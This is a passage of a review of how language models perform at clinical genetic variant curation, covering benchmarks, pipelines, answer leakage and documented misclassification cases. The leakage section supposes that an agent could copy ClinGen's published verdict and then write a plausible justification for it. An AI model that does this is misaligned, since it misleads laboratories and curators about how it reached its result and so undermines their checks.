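| o3-mini, January 2025 | 47% | 75% | 49% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, February 2025 | 36% | 72% | 39% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 42% | 75% | 38% | 48% |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | 50% | 57% | 48% | 46% |

Although o4-mini was the most precise model at choosing codes, it did little better than chance at judging whether a code was met. The small, cheap GPT-4o-mini was the best at rejecting unmet codes. Worked examples helped less than before. Ten of them raised GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.634 to 0.657, and more examples lowered it again.

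These errors matter more than random ones would because most are false acceptances. Five of the eight models accepted about two-thirds of the codes. Each false acceptance adds points in the direction of the code, so errors across several papers tend to accumulate instead of cancelling out.

Part of the explanation may be that the unmet codes were hard cases. Curators have little reason to cite a paper for a code it obviously doesn't meet, so many of these papers probably contained evidence that looked relevant but fell short. The *CDH1* experiments that the expert panel declined to use are an example. A model that recognises relevant evidence but cannot judge whether it is sufficient would produce roughly the pattern in the table.

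### Scoring genes and explaining the answer

For the third task, Queen and colleagues gave four of the models papers that ClinGen's curators had used to score gene-disease validity. All 336 test entries date from after 7 July 2024. The curators had listed an average of 1.3 pieces of experimental evidence per paper. The average was 2.3 for GPT-4o, 2.5 for DeepSeek R1, 3.1 for Llama 4 and 3.4 for o4-mini.

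The long lists contained most of the evidence categories the curators had chosen (84% for o4-mini and 79% for GPT-4o). GPT-4o had the best precision of the four models, but only 49% of its categories matched the curators'. Some of the surplus may be real evidence, since curators can leave out a sound experiment once a gene has reached the cap on experimental points. Even so, a pipeline that added up everything on o4-mini's list would count about two extra items per paper, enough to lift some genes from limited to moderate.

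The models were also poor at judging how good an experiment was. When a model had found the right category, Queen and colleagues checked whether it had raised, lowered or kept the default score as the curator had. o4-mini matched the curator 45% of the time, GPT-4o 34% and Llama 4 13%. o4-mini's scores were off by an average of 19% of the permitted range, or about 0.7 points for a human "rescue" experiment. DeepSeek R1 broke the required format in 38% of its answers, so those answers could not go into a database.

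In the last test, Queen and colleagues took the cases in which a model had chosen the right code and compared its explanation with the curator's. Without examples, GPT-4o's explanation agreed with the curator's in 49% of cases, Llama 4's in 53% and o4-mini's in 66%. With 30 examples, the figures were 70%, 56% and 68%. Multiplying o4-mini's precision of 0.42 by its 66% agreement rate without examples suggests that only about 28% of the codes it suggested were correct and had an explanation that agreed with the curator's.

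When the model gives the right code for the wrong reason, the reviewer has little cause to look further and can miss the error. The model may have described a different experiment or even invented a result. If the laboratory stores the explanation as its evidence summary, the next curator to look at the variant will work from the same wrong explanation.

The agreement figures are rough because another language model made the comparisons. That model had an F1 score of 0.74 when checked against a small set of human comparisons, so some of the apparent disagreements are its mistakes. Queen and colleagues also suspect that examples helped partly by teaching the models ClinGen's writing style, which would make their explanations look more like ClinGen's without making them more accurate.

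### How far the CGBench results can be trusted

CGBench left out supplementary files, figures and tables, so a model could miss evidence that the curator had seen. This could explain some of the missed codes, but it explains the false acceptances less convincingly, since a careful reader who couldn't find the evidence would answer "not met".

Only about 20% of the papers that curators had cited for variants were freely available in a usable form, so CGBench gives little evidence about the other 80%. Queen and colleagues also restricted verification to decisions that relied on one paper. Curators often have to combine several, for instance to count unrelated patients, and CGBench does not test that. Each panel also has few items, with a median of five, so the benchmark can't show whether a model is safe to use for a particular gene.

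The answer key records what ClinGen's curators decided, and it contains errors. A model that correctly reads a paper the curator misread would be marked wrong. Human curators disagree often enough for this to affect scores, so a perfect score isn't expected. But disagreement among experts is unlikely to explain why a model accepts more than half of the codes that a panel had rejected.

The models might have done better with different prompts. Most of the results come from a single general prompt, and adding examples improved performance, which shows that a laboratory could do better with some effort. AutoPM3 is a clearer example of how much the surrounding software matters.

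### AutoPM3 and the variant on the other gene copy

ClinGen's curators use PM3, the code for a known pathogenic variant on the other copy of the gene, more than any other literature code. In *AutoPM3*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool to extract this evidence. They also compiled a dataset of 1,027 pairs of variants and papers from ClinGen's records. They tested the tool on the 195 pairs whose papers were openly available and used other pairs to train the model.

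AutoPM3 runs on small models that a hospital can install on its own computer. The main one is an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 (April 2024), which the team trained further on curators' comments. The tool generates the different names a variant may have, then searches the text for passages that contain any of them. It also loads the paper's tables into a database, where a second small model writes queries to find the patient's row.

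Li and colleagues asked AutoPM3 whether a paper mentioned a given variant. Half the variants were decoys that the paper did not mention, and AutoPM3 answered correctly 86.1% of the time. They also asked which variant the patient had on the other gene copy, and AutoPM3 found 72.5% of the variants that the curators had recorded. No other method they tried, including systems with models nine times larger, found even 30% of these.

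Most of the gain came from the handling of tables. The 8-billion-parameter model found 31% of the second variants without the database and 71% with it. The further training added less than 2 points. Larger models also improved with the database, by about 20 points. Genotypes usually appear in tables, one patient to a row, and a model that receives the table as a long string of text can easily mix up which variants belong to the same patient.

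Most of the remaining misses involved information that appeared only in figures or supplementary files, which AutoPM3 can't read. Table errors were the next most common cause. A miss usually leaves a variant with fewer points than it should have, which can keep it classified as a VUS.

The 72.5% is a recall figure, so it doesn't measure how often AutoPM3 names a wrong second variant. Li and colleagues considered false positives for this question too cumbersome to count. False positives matter as much as misses, because they can add PM3 points for a patient who doesn't qualify. In a trial on a new variant, AutoPM3 produced a false positive from a table in one of nine papers, which the team expected a user to spot from the summary. The tool sensibly shows the source row or passage and leaves the PM3 decision to the curator. It took a little over a minute per paper, while the team estimated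 that a professional would need more than an hour.

### Extracting genes for congenital heart disease

The highest scores come from an extraction task, which involves no grading. *Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype extraction* (Yin, Leung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 406 papers about 180 genes from CHDgene, a database of genes that cause heart malformations present at birth. Given one example in the prompt, the models had to extract the gene's symbol and full name, the disease, and the type of heart defect.

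| Model and release date | Average accuracy over the four fields |
|---|---|
| Grok-4, July 2025 | 97.6% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 94.0% |
| Qwen-3.5, 2026 | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 87.7% |

Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) scored between GPT-4o and Qwen-3.5. Gene symbols were the easiest field, and diseases and heart defects were harder. DeepSeek R1 got 82% of the diseases right.

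Yin and colleagues pooled a model's answers from all the papers on a gene and counted a field as correct if at least one answer matched the database, so these figures are not error rates per paper. Suppose a gene has two papers and a model reads each correctly 75% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get at least one right 94% of the time, which is GPT-5's score. For heart defects, a list counted as correct if it included one correct item, whatever else it contained. The team states this limitation and recommends measuring accuracy for each paper before anyone relies on the models.

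Other features made the task easier than curation. Every gene was already an accepted cause of heart disease, so no model had to recognise a weak or refuted link. All the models passed a check that required them to reject 406 unrelated papers, but those papers weren't about genetics. The team also put the gene's symbol in the name of each PDF file, which would have revealed the answer to any model that could see the file name.

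An earlier, smaller version of the study, *Can large language models reliably extract human disease genes*, covered 23 genes. GPT-4o got every gene name right but only 78% of the diseases and 77% of the heart defects. The two versions indicate that models can reliably recognise which gene a paper is about and that the better 2025 models also identify the disease well. They don't show whether a model can judge how strong the evidence for the gene is.

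### What newer models have changed

The best evidence on newer models grading papers comes from Baylor College of Medicine. *Accelerating Variant Interpretation with Large Reasoning Models* (Murugan) describes a test that used 281 papers on 128 variants in 58 genes. The models graded PS4 evidence by counting the unrelated patients in a paper who had both the variant and the right disease. The three larger models, o3 (April 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025), agreed with expert curators about 85% to 90% of the time.

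In one of the examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro applied the panel's rules instead of simply counting patients. A paper on colorectal cancer listed 14 patients with a variant in *MUTYH*, and the model found all of them in a supplementary table. It reported zero cases for PS4 because the rules for this recessive condition excluded all 14, and it flagged the result for expert review.

This is an improvement on CGBench's results, though its size is uncertain. Murugan tested only one code, while CGBench covered many, and the Baylor system gave the models a prepared summary of the panel's rules and access to supplementary material. The models also found the variant in nearly every paper that contained it, but only 13 of the 281 papers lacked it, so the test provides little evidence about false matches. The remaining errors included counting relatives as unrelated patients, failing to notice that a case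 came from an earlier publication, and misapplying the guidelines. Murugan also ran the models ten times each on 20 papers and concluded that laboratories still need safeguards for reproducibility, so the variation that Aronson and colleagues found in GPT-4 evidently persists.

A small change to the prompt can greatly alter the evidence that a model extracts. In *OtoVCE*, Ye, Wang and Chen (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) grade papers on 1,930 hearing-loss variants twice. The papers and grading rules were the same both times, but one prompt also included a prediction of how the variant disrupts the protein. With the prediction, the model cited 7 times as many papers and extracted measurements for far more variants.

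Along with the increase in evidence, the grades became better at separating harmful from harmless variants, which suggests that the model had been overlooking useful results. But the prediction used as a cue came from another AI model, which was trained on ClinVar's classifications, so it may have hinted at the answer. Ye and colleagues confirmed that all 3,185 cited papers exist in PubMed, the main index of medical literature, which rules out invented references but not misreadings of real papers.

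Most results so far for late-2026 models concern other tasks. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClinGeX, an AI agent that runs on DeepSeek-V4, matched ClinGen's gene-disease grades in 53.0% of 66 cases, against 35.5% for the best rival. But ClinGeX has to find its own evidence, so a wrong grade may come from missing a paper rather than misreading one. GPT-5.4 solved 8.9% of the 129 genomic analysis problems in OpenAI's *GeneBench Pro*, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7%, but these problems do not involve grading a paper under a panel's rules.

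Some researchers use the newest models but don't let them do the grading. The curators behind *criTRia*, a system for classifying diseases caused by repeated stretches of DNA, used GPT-5.5 to draft evidence summaries and flag inconsistencies. People assigned every score, and another person checked each summary against the paper.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published CGBench results for a model released after April 2025. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (2026), a newer benchmark based on ClinGen's records, tested only GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. Current models would very probably do better at choosing codes, since they follow long instructions and read tables more accurately. It is harder to predict whether they would reject more unmet codes. Among the eight models in CGBench, newer models and those that reason step by step were not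 reliably better at this, and the Baylor results don't list it separately. A laboratory that asks a 2026 model whether a paper meets a code therefore has to measure for itself how often the model accepts a code that the paper doesn't meet.

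## Tests of pipelines that find the papers and propose a classification

Developers have built pipelines that search for papers, discard the irrelevant ones, read the rest and suggest evidence codes or a class for a variant, using language models for some of the steps. Each step works only on what the previous one kept, so losses build up. The pipeline in *Evidence Aggregator* (2025) found 97% of the relevant papers on its benchmark and 92% of the variants in them, and it got about 80% of the details right. If these errors are independent, the pipeline correctly extracts about 71% of the details in the relevant papers.

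### From a variant to an evidence report

Ali Saadat and Jacques Fellay, of the Swiss university EPFL, built a pipeline for laboratory experiments, the evidence behind PS3 and BS3. They call it AcmGENTIC and describe it in *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, from March 2026. A curator enters the variant's position in the genome and the change in the DNA. The pipeline then works through six steps:

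1. It collects the variant's other names. These include its "rs number" (an identifier in public databases), its position in two versions of the reference genome, and the change it makes to the protein.
2. It searches LitVar2, an index of the variants that papers mention, for the rs number.
3. A language model reads each abstract and keeps the papers that seem to report experiments on variants.
4. The pipeline downloads the full papers where it can, and the curator can add others by hand.
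5. A language model looks for the variant in each paper, records the experiments, and proposes a direction (PS3 or BS3) and a strength. It may also answer "not clear".
6. A language model combines the results from all the papers, and the pipeline produces a report that shows the curator where each finding came from.

The search in step 2 depends on the rs number, which a newly discovered variant may not have. Saadat and Fellay tested steps 3 and 5 separately, using papers that ClinGen's curators had already cited. They did not measure how many papers the search finds or how often the final report is right.

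*VarLitBench and VarLitAgent for Benchmarking and Automating LLM-Assisted Functional Evidence Curation* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, appears to be a later version of the same work. The tasks and the scores of the two original models, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, are the same. The 2026 paper adds two Anthropic models from autumn 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

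### Papers lost at the abstract

For the screening test, Saadat and Fellay gave each model 1,058 abstracts. Half came from papers that curators had used for PS3 or BS3, and half from papers that curators had cited for variants with neither code. GPT-4o-mini missed 51 of the 529 relevant papers and kept 217 of the others, while o4-mini missed 61 and kept 186. Keeping some of the others may have been correct, since a paper cited for its patients can also contain an experiment.

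The newer models hardly improved on this. All four models in VarLitBench found between 87% and 90% of the relevant papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best F1 score, at 0.792, while the score calculated from o4-mini's counts is 0.791. Performance is probably limited because abstracts contain little information about individual variants.

Suppose a search returns 200 papers and 10 of them contain useful experiments. At o4-mini's rates, the screen would keep about 9 of the 10 and 67 of the other 190. The curator would have 76 papers to read instead of 200. AcmGENTIC's report also lists the papers it rejected, so the curator could still recover the tenth useful paper, but only by looking through those 124.

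Paywalls also exclude papers. ClinGen had applied PS3 or BS3 to 1,709 variants, but the benchmark contains only 529 variant-paper pairs, partly because it includes only papers the program could download. In a laboratory, somebody has to notice that a paywalled paper is missing and add it.

### Finding the variant under another name

A variant in *LDLR*, a gene linked to inherited high cholesterol, shows how matching can fail. Its current protein name is D482H, which means that histidine (H) replaces aspartic acid (D) at position 482. It appears as D461H in a paper from the late 1990s, because the paper's numbering leaves out 21 amino acids that the cell cuts off the start of the protein. The paper's DNA position is also off by one.

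Murugan, whose team at Baylor tested models on counting patients for PS4, shows how four models handled this paper. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised D461H as the same variant. o4-mini reported that the variant was absent. Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) identified D461H as a possible older name and included it in its search, but reported that the paper did not contain the variant, even though it is in the first table.

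Across all 281 papers in that test, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini missed at least twice as many variants as the other three models:

| Model | Variant present, model missed it | Variant absent, model "found" it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 268 | 1 of 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 268 | 0 of 13 |
| o3 | 6 of 268 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 268 | 4 of 13 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 268 | 0 of 13 |

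In four cases, Claude Sonnet 4 matched the variant under review to a paper that did not mention it. These errors are a warning, even though so few of the papers lacked the variant.

AcmGENTIC missed many more variants. After checking the variants' names, Saadat and Fellay had 466 pairs of a variant and a paper that a curator had cited for it. GPT-4o-mini failed to match 121 of them (26%) and o4-mini failed on 137 (29%). But o4-mini missed only 7% in Baylor's test, so the model alone does not explain the failures. The Baylor system could read supplementary files, and AcmGENTIC is designed to give no answer when a match is uncertain. The two tests also used different papers, so their rates are not strictly comparable.

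A more serious gap in the AcmGENTIC test is that it could not measure how often the pipeline matches a paper to the wrong variant, because every pair of paper and variant was genuine. Some of the pipeline's matching rules could cause such errors. They let the model accept a plausible name in non-standard notation, which o4-mini did 42 times and GPT-4o-mini 56 times. They also let it assume that a paper testing a single variant in the gene is about the variant under review, which o4-mini did three times. The scores for direction would not necessarily reveal a false match either. Most of the experiments found damage, so a model that read the wrong variant's result would usually still give the expected answer.

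### Right direction, wrong strength

Saadat and Fellay report that o4-mini judged the direction of the evidence correctly 96.3% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 92.6%. Those figures cover only the papers for which the model found the variant and gave an answer. Over all 466 pairs, the results were:

| Result | o4-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction | 285 | 312 |
| Wrong direction | 11 | 25 |
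| No decision | 170 | 129 |

Always answering "damaging" would have been right about 90% of the time on the papers each model judged, and GPT-4o-mini was only 3 percentage points better. The few experiments in which the variant protein worked normally are more informative. o4-mini called 5 of 29 such results damaging, and GPT-4o-mini called 22 of 35 damaging. o4-mini mistook 6 of 267 damaging results for normal ones, and GPT-4o-mini mistook 3 of 302.

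The benchmark had only 29 normal results, so o4-mini's true rate of recognising them could be from about 65% to 92%. This rate matters more in a laboratory than in the benchmark, because a laboratory reviewing its VUS is likely to see a larger share of normal results. In the *BRCA2* study described earlier, 45 of 54 VUS turned out to be likely benign. If half of the experiments showed normal function, about 15% of o4-mini's "damaging" answers and about 39% of GPT-4o-mini's would be wrong.

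Newer models may do better on normal results, but the published F1 scores do not show whether they do. o4-mini still had the highest F1 for direction in VarLitBench, at 0.979, ahead of both Claude models. However, F1 does not count correctly identified normal results, and answering "damaging" every time would score about 0.95 on the papers that o4-mini judged.

Strength was much harder to assign than direction. o4-mini chose the correct strength from four options for 100 of the 296 papers it judged, and GPT-4o-mini did so for 121 of 337. o4-mini got both direction and strength right for 95 papers, about a fifth of the 466. In the later version, strength was still difficult to assign for all four models.

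Strength is hard to assess partly because the evidence for it is often in figures or supplementary files. Saadat and Fellay built a mode that examines figures and tables separately, but did not test its accuracy. The models also worked from ClinGen's general criteria for strength, whereas the curators' answers reflect their panels' own rules, including caps on strength. The answer key may contain errors, because another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, extracted the codes and strengths from the curators' comments.

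The instructions for step 6, which the benchmark did not test, define strong evidence as several well-validated assays with at least two papers in agreement, and associate very strong evidence with an OddsPath calculation. Under the rules of Brnich and colleagues, however, a second paper that agrees does not by itself raise the strength, and an OddsPath can justify any level from supporting upwards. A model that followed the instructions perfectly would therefore apply the same wrong criteria to every variant and give some of them too many points.

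Combining the steps gives a rough estimate for the whole pipeline. If the papers lost at screening were otherwise typical, AcmGENTIC with o4-mini would report the right direction of the evidence for about 54% of the papers that curators had used, and the wrong direction for about 2%. It would report both the right direction and the right strength for about 18%. Papers missed by the initial search would lower these figures. The pipeline therefore loses evidence far more often than it reverses its direction, and an unassisted pipeline would tend to leave variants as VUS. Reviewers need to look for missing papers as well as check the summaries they receive.

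### Proposing the final class

Other developers test the final classification instead of the individual steps. One such test covers 8,387 variants that 35 ClinGen panels had classified. Mamidi Health, the company behind an AI agent called AIVA, ran the agent on these variants with Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), as it recalls in Mamidi Health's *Benchmarking AIVA (Part 2)*. AIVA received the variant, the gene, the disease and the inheritance pattern. With pathogenic and likely pathogenic counted as one class, and benign and likely benign as another, it agreed with ClinGen on 81% of the variants. Its errors were:

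| ClinGen's class | AIVA's class | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | VUS | 540 |
| VUS | Pathogenic | 464 |
| Pathogenic | VUS | 404 |
| VUS | Benign | 137 |
| Benign | Pathogenic | 18 |
| Pathogenic | Benign | 1 |

AIVA called a benign variant pathogenic, or the reverse, in only 19 of its 1,564 errors, but it also called about one in six of ClinGen's VUS pathogenic. About 13% of the variants that AIVA called pathogenic were VUS or benign according to ClinGen. Some of these may not be errors, since AIVA could have found evidence published after the panel's decision.

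The results varied greatly between panels. AIVA's score, an average of its F1 scores for the three classes, was 97% for genes behind brain malformations and 48% for *TP53*. BIAS-2015, a program that applies fixed rules and uses no language model, scored 59% on *TP53* and scored higher than AIVA on 8 of the 35 panels. Overall, AIVA scored 80.5% and BIAS-2015 75.3%. AIVA used the general ACMG/AMP criteria, so it may have scored lower where a panel's own rules differ most from them.

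A pipeline can do well on a test like this without reading papers well. Population databases and prediction software are enough to classify many variants, so reading errors may barely affect the overall score. OtoVCE, the hearing-loss system of Ye and colleagues, allows a direct comparison because it first applies 17 rules based on databases and predictions, then sends a variant to DeepSeek-V3 for a literature review only if those rules leave its classification uncertain.

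Ye and colleagues measured performance as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pathogenic variant gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing would give 0.5. On 8,096 variants, the rules alone reached 0.965, and adding the literature review raised this to 0.976. With the review, the share of pathogenic variants that the system found at its own cut-off also rose by 5.5 percentage points. On the main test set of 1,885 variants, the whole system reached 0.997, but a protein model that uses no papers reached 0.993 alone. On their own, the strengths that DeepSeek-V3 had assigned to the literature gave an AUC of 0.715 with the cue about how the variant disrupts the protein, and 0.537 without it.

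ClinGen's hearing-loss panel had classified only 50 of the test variants. On these, OtoVCE's agreement with the panel had a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. There were no reversals among the 27 variants that both had called either pathogenic or benign, but the true reversal rate could still be as high as about 10%.

OtoVCE may be more useful for choosing which VUS to investigate. Among the variants its rules left uncertain, 211 were one supporting code short of likely pathogenic, and 207 of those (98%) were pathogenic or likely pathogenic in the databases. But the test variants already had classifications. Most real VUS that laboratories later reclassify turn out to be benign, so a laboratory should expect a lower success rate.

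A system that proposes findings for a whole patient has to reject many more candidates. In *AIVARI Agent*, Kang, Kim and colleagues tested one on 300 clinical cases with 6,460 possible links between a patient's genes and a disease. Its sensitivity was 90.5% when related links were grouped together, but only 35.1% of the individual links it selected were correct, so a reviewer would have to discard almost two false links for each correct one.

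### Counting mentions as evidence

*Automating ACMG variant classifications with BIAS-2015 v2.1.1* (Eisenhart, Brickey and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that assigns PS3 without reading the experiment. BIAS-2015 looks the variant up in AVADA, a database that an earlier text-mining program compiled from published papers. If AVADA lists any papers for the variant, BIAS-2015 applies PS3 at a strength that depends on how many there are.

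A paper's mention of a variant is a poor substitute for experimental evidence. The paper may describe a patient without any laboratory work, be one of several reports on the same family, or even show that the variant is harmless. BIAS-2015 does not assign BS3 automatically, so an experiment with a normal result can count towards pathogenic but never towards benign. If a database like AVADA included the *BRCA2* study, the 45 variants that the study could reclassify as likely benign would each gain evidence of pathogenicity.

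Using the number of papers to predict pathogenicity can still improve a benchmark score, because researchers are more likely to write about a variant if they suspect that it causes disease. This shortcut is least useful for a much-discussed VUS, where several papers may repeat the same inconclusive evidence and each one adds to the count.

BIAS-2015 has a similar weakness in how it applies PS4, the code for variants that are more common in patients. When the program has no association study for a variant, it can apply PS4 at supporting strength because the variant is very rare in TOPMed, a large collection of sequenced genomes. Rarity is already the basis for another code, PM2, so the program can count the same evidence twice.

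In the developers' own test on 8,703 ClinGen variants, BIAS-2015 found 74% of the pathogenic ones, and 82% of those it called pathogenic were pathogenic according to ClinGen. Eisenhart and colleagues consider manual review essential, and the program lists the papers behind each PS3 so that a curator can check them. But it annotated and classified more than three million ClinVar variants in 38 minutes, far too many to review by hand. A language model that reads the papers should improve on counting them, provided it can recognise a normal result and find the correct variant.

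### Whether the system could have known the answer

The journal *Science Translational Medicine* describes the pipeline in *AI-CURA, an automated LLM workflow for high-accuracy genetic variant classification* as performing on par with human experts, which is the boldest claim for a pipeline. Any comparison with experts can be misleading if the system had access to their answers. ClinGen publishes its classifications with the codes and reasoning, so a model may have learned them in training, or an agent may look them up during the test. This problem, called leakage, matters because laboratories most need help with variants that no panel has classified, where the system has no expert answer to draw on.

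| System or test | Could it look up the answer during the test? | Could the answer have influenced it earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| AcmGENTIC | No, the model received only the paper and the variant's names | Yes, through the model's training |
| Baylor's PS4 test | Probably not, since the team supplied the papers | Less likely, since the benchmark was unpublished |
| AIVA | Yes, unless the company blocked ClinVar and ClinGen | Yes, through the model's training |
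| OtoVCE | Partly, since one test set came from a database it also uses for evidence | Possibly, through DeepSeek-V3's training |
| BIAS-2015 | Yes, it uses expert-panel verdicts in ClinVar as evidence | Yes, the developers tuned it on the test variants |

AIVA is the most doubtful case. Mamidi Health describes it as an agent that queries databases and searches the literature while it works. The *aiva-agent* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, documents a released version that can search the web and includes an example request for a variant's ClinVar classification. The tested version may have been different, but if it had the same access, AIVA could have copied ClinGen's verdict and then written a plausible justification. ClinVar contains the panels' answers for all of the variants, so AIVA's 81% agreement suggests that it did not do this consistently. The company would still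 have to repeat the test with those records blocked to find out how well AIVA classifies a new variant.

The design of BIAS-2015 lets test answers leak into its classifications. The PP5 code counts a reputable source's earlier pathogenic classification as evidence, and BP6 does the same for benign classifications. BIAS-2015 lets an expert panel's pathogenic classification in ClinVar decide the class on its own unless there is strong conflicting evidence, and all of the test variants came from those panels. Eisenhart and colleagues argue that the effect was limited because the two codes applied to only 2,000 to 3,000 of the 8,703 variants, but that is roughly a quarter to a third of the test. They also chose the thresholds for other codes by trying different values on the same ClinGen data, so the program's accuracy on new variants is probably lower than in the test.

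Ye and colleagues took more care. They trained their protein model only on classifications from before 2024, tested it on later ones, and withheld one gene from training entirely. These precautions don't cover DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024 and could have learned some of the later classifications. They respond that DeepSeek-V3 never proposes a class and only assigns strengths to evidence, each with a citation to a real paper. This reduces the risk, but a model that has learned that a variant is pathogenic could still rate an ambiguous experiment as stronger evidence than it is and cite a real paper for it.

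Ye and colleagues used the Deafness Variation Database as an external test set, but OtoVCE also draws on that database for evidence and for citations to follow up, so the test was not fully independent. The AUC on this set was 0.917, the lowest of the four test sets, so the overlap did not produce a suspiciously good result.

In AcmGENTIC, o4-mini got two-thirds of the strengths wrong. This is some reassurance that it had not simply memorized ClinGen's records, which give the strengths as well as the directions. A dated cut-off also helps guard against memorization, and Queen and colleagues used one in the gene-scoring part of CGBench.

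*aiDIVA*, a system that ranks a patient's variants by how likely they are to explain the disease, gives some idea of how much prior information can help. It placed the right variant in its top three in 97.4% of cases that predated its training and involved a variant already in ClinVar or another database. For cases collected after training, with variants that nobody had reported before, it did so in 93.3%, so the failure rate rose from 2.6% to 6.7%. Leakage may not be the only cause, because published evidence makes a variant easier to assess even without leakage. Ranking is also a less strict test than classification, since the right variant only has to reach the top three.

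### Three benchmarks called VariantBench

Three unrelated benchmarks are named VariantBench, and none of them measures how well a model reads papers to assign ACMG/AMP codes. *VariantBench* (Basharat, Plotkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can apply the codes to evidence already prepared for them. It has 100 missense variants and five codes, which cover how common a variant is, its scores from prediction software, and whether a known pathogenic variant makes the same change to the protein. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o did better than the older Claude 3 Opus. The models handled population frequencies well but often failed to use the code for a matching pathogenic variant, which is strong evidence, unless the prompt pointed out the match.

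LatchBio's *VariantBench*, from July 2026, tests an earlier stage of the work, in which an AI agent has to find or analyse the variants in sequencing data. Only 6 of the 118 tasks concern diagnosis or pathogenicity. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, each passing 42.1% of attempts. Agents often completed the standard steps but failed when the data needed closer inspection, for example in repetitive stretches of DNA. Mistakes at this stage can make good curation useless, because the laboratory may correctly classify a variant that the patient does not have.

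*VariantBench* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, is the benchmark closest to literature curation, but it covers how variants affect drug response. It has 79,592 questions about single papers and 394 longer tasks that require the model to combine papers or recreate prescribing guidelines. The answers come from curators at ClinPGx, a database of genes and drug response, who do not apply the ACMG/AMP criteria. A good score would therefore not show that a model can tell when an experiment meets PS3.

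## Recorded misclassifications and how they spread

Benchmarks measure how often models make mistakes, but not what happens after a laboratory acts on one. The best evidence on that comes from three cases in human curation, which researchers, journalists and a court have documented from beginning to end. People, not language models, caused the errors and delays in all three.

### Heart-muscle variants and the missing controls

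Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, affects about 1 in 500 people and sometimes kills young athletes. Laboratories look for the variant responsible so that a patient's relatives can find out whether they carry it. *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* (Manrai, Funke and colleagues, 2016) showed that some of the variants laboratories had reported to patients were harmless.

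The error began in the original studies. In 2002, researchers linked the variant P82S in the gene *TNNI3* to the disease in a study of 31 patients and 85 controls. In 2003, a French team linked G278E in *MYBPC3* to the same disease in a study of 197 patients and 100 controls. Both variants are far more common in people of African ancestry. The French patients were mostly European but included some people of African ancestry, and neither study explicitly recruited Black controls. A harmless variant could therefore appear in a patient but not in the controls, and so look like the cause of the disease.

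G278E makes up 1.57% of the copies of the gene in Black Americans and 0.012% in white Americans. At those rates, a study has about a 2% chance of finding the variant at least once in 100 white controls and a 96% chance in 100 Black controls. Manrai and colleagues calculated that a group of 200 controls would have had a 50% chance of ruling the variant out if only 20 of them had been Black.

The variants then entered the Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD), a commercial catalogue whose staff collect disease variants from published papers. They also appeared in patient reports from the Laboratory for Molecular Medicine, part of the Boston hospital group that later tested GPT-4. Between 2005 and 2007, seven patients received reports that classified P82S or G278E as "pathogenic" or "presumed pathogenic". All seven were of African ancestry or had no ancestry on record. In five of the reports,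 the harmless variant was the most serious finding reported. Six more patients received reports that listed one of the two variants as uncertain or debated.

Most of these patients did have the disease, so the main danger was to their families. Relatives who carried the variant could face years of unnecessary heart checks and advice to give up sport, while those without it might stop having checks even though they had inherited the real cause.

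Genetic data that the Exome Sequencing Project had published on 4,300 white and 2,203 Black Americans revealed the error. Far more of these people carried supposed cardiomyopathy variants than could have the disease. Five variants accounted for 74% of the carriers. The most common, K247R in *TNNT2*, is so widespread among Black Americans that fewer than 1% of its carriers could have cardiomyopathy, even if every Black American with the disease carried the variant.

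The Boston laboratory reclassified its reported variants as benign. In 2016, HGMD still listed four of the five as disease-causing, 9 to 14 years after the original papers. Manrai and colleagues could not tell from the records whether anyone had recontacted the families.

A curator or language model that extracted every detail of the two papers correctly would still have made this error, because the variant was present in patients and absent from controls. Curators now routinely check population frequencies, which helps prevent such errors. This check works less well for rare variants in groups that the databases cover poorly. For example, one reference set of 66 people of Mexican ancestry gave only a 12% chance of ruling out a harmless variant with a frequency of 0.1%.

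### A family wrongly diagnosed with long QT syndrome

In the second case, a 13-year-old boy's heart suddenly stopped. The autopsy did not explain why, so his relatives had genetic tests for inherited heart conditions. The tests found a variant in a heart gene on his father's side of the family. Doctors diagnosed more than 20 relatives with long QT syndrome, a heart rhythm disorder that can cause sudden death. They also implanted a defibrillator in the boy's brother, which later gave him two shocks he did not need, according to Mayo Clinic's *Sudden cardiac death of teen reminds physicians of promises, challenges of precision medicine*.

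Begley (2016) reported in *Genetic testing fumbles, revealing 'dark side' of precision medicine* that the wrong classification came from the database the testing company used, which listed the variant as the cause of a serious disorder. A newer database indicated that the variant was harmless. In addition, nobody had tested the dead boy himself, and the doctors accepted the result even though his relatives showed no signs of the disease.

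The family discovered the mistake by asking for a second opinion. Michael Ackerman, a genetic cardiologist at the Mayo Clinic, found that none of the relatives he examined had symptoms. Their electrocardiograms showed no sign of long QT syndrome at rest or on a treadmill. His team then sequenced the boy's DNA and found that he had died of a heart muscle disease caused by a different variant, which none of his relatives had. The case lasted about five years, according to WTVR's *A hidden risk of genetic testing* (2016).

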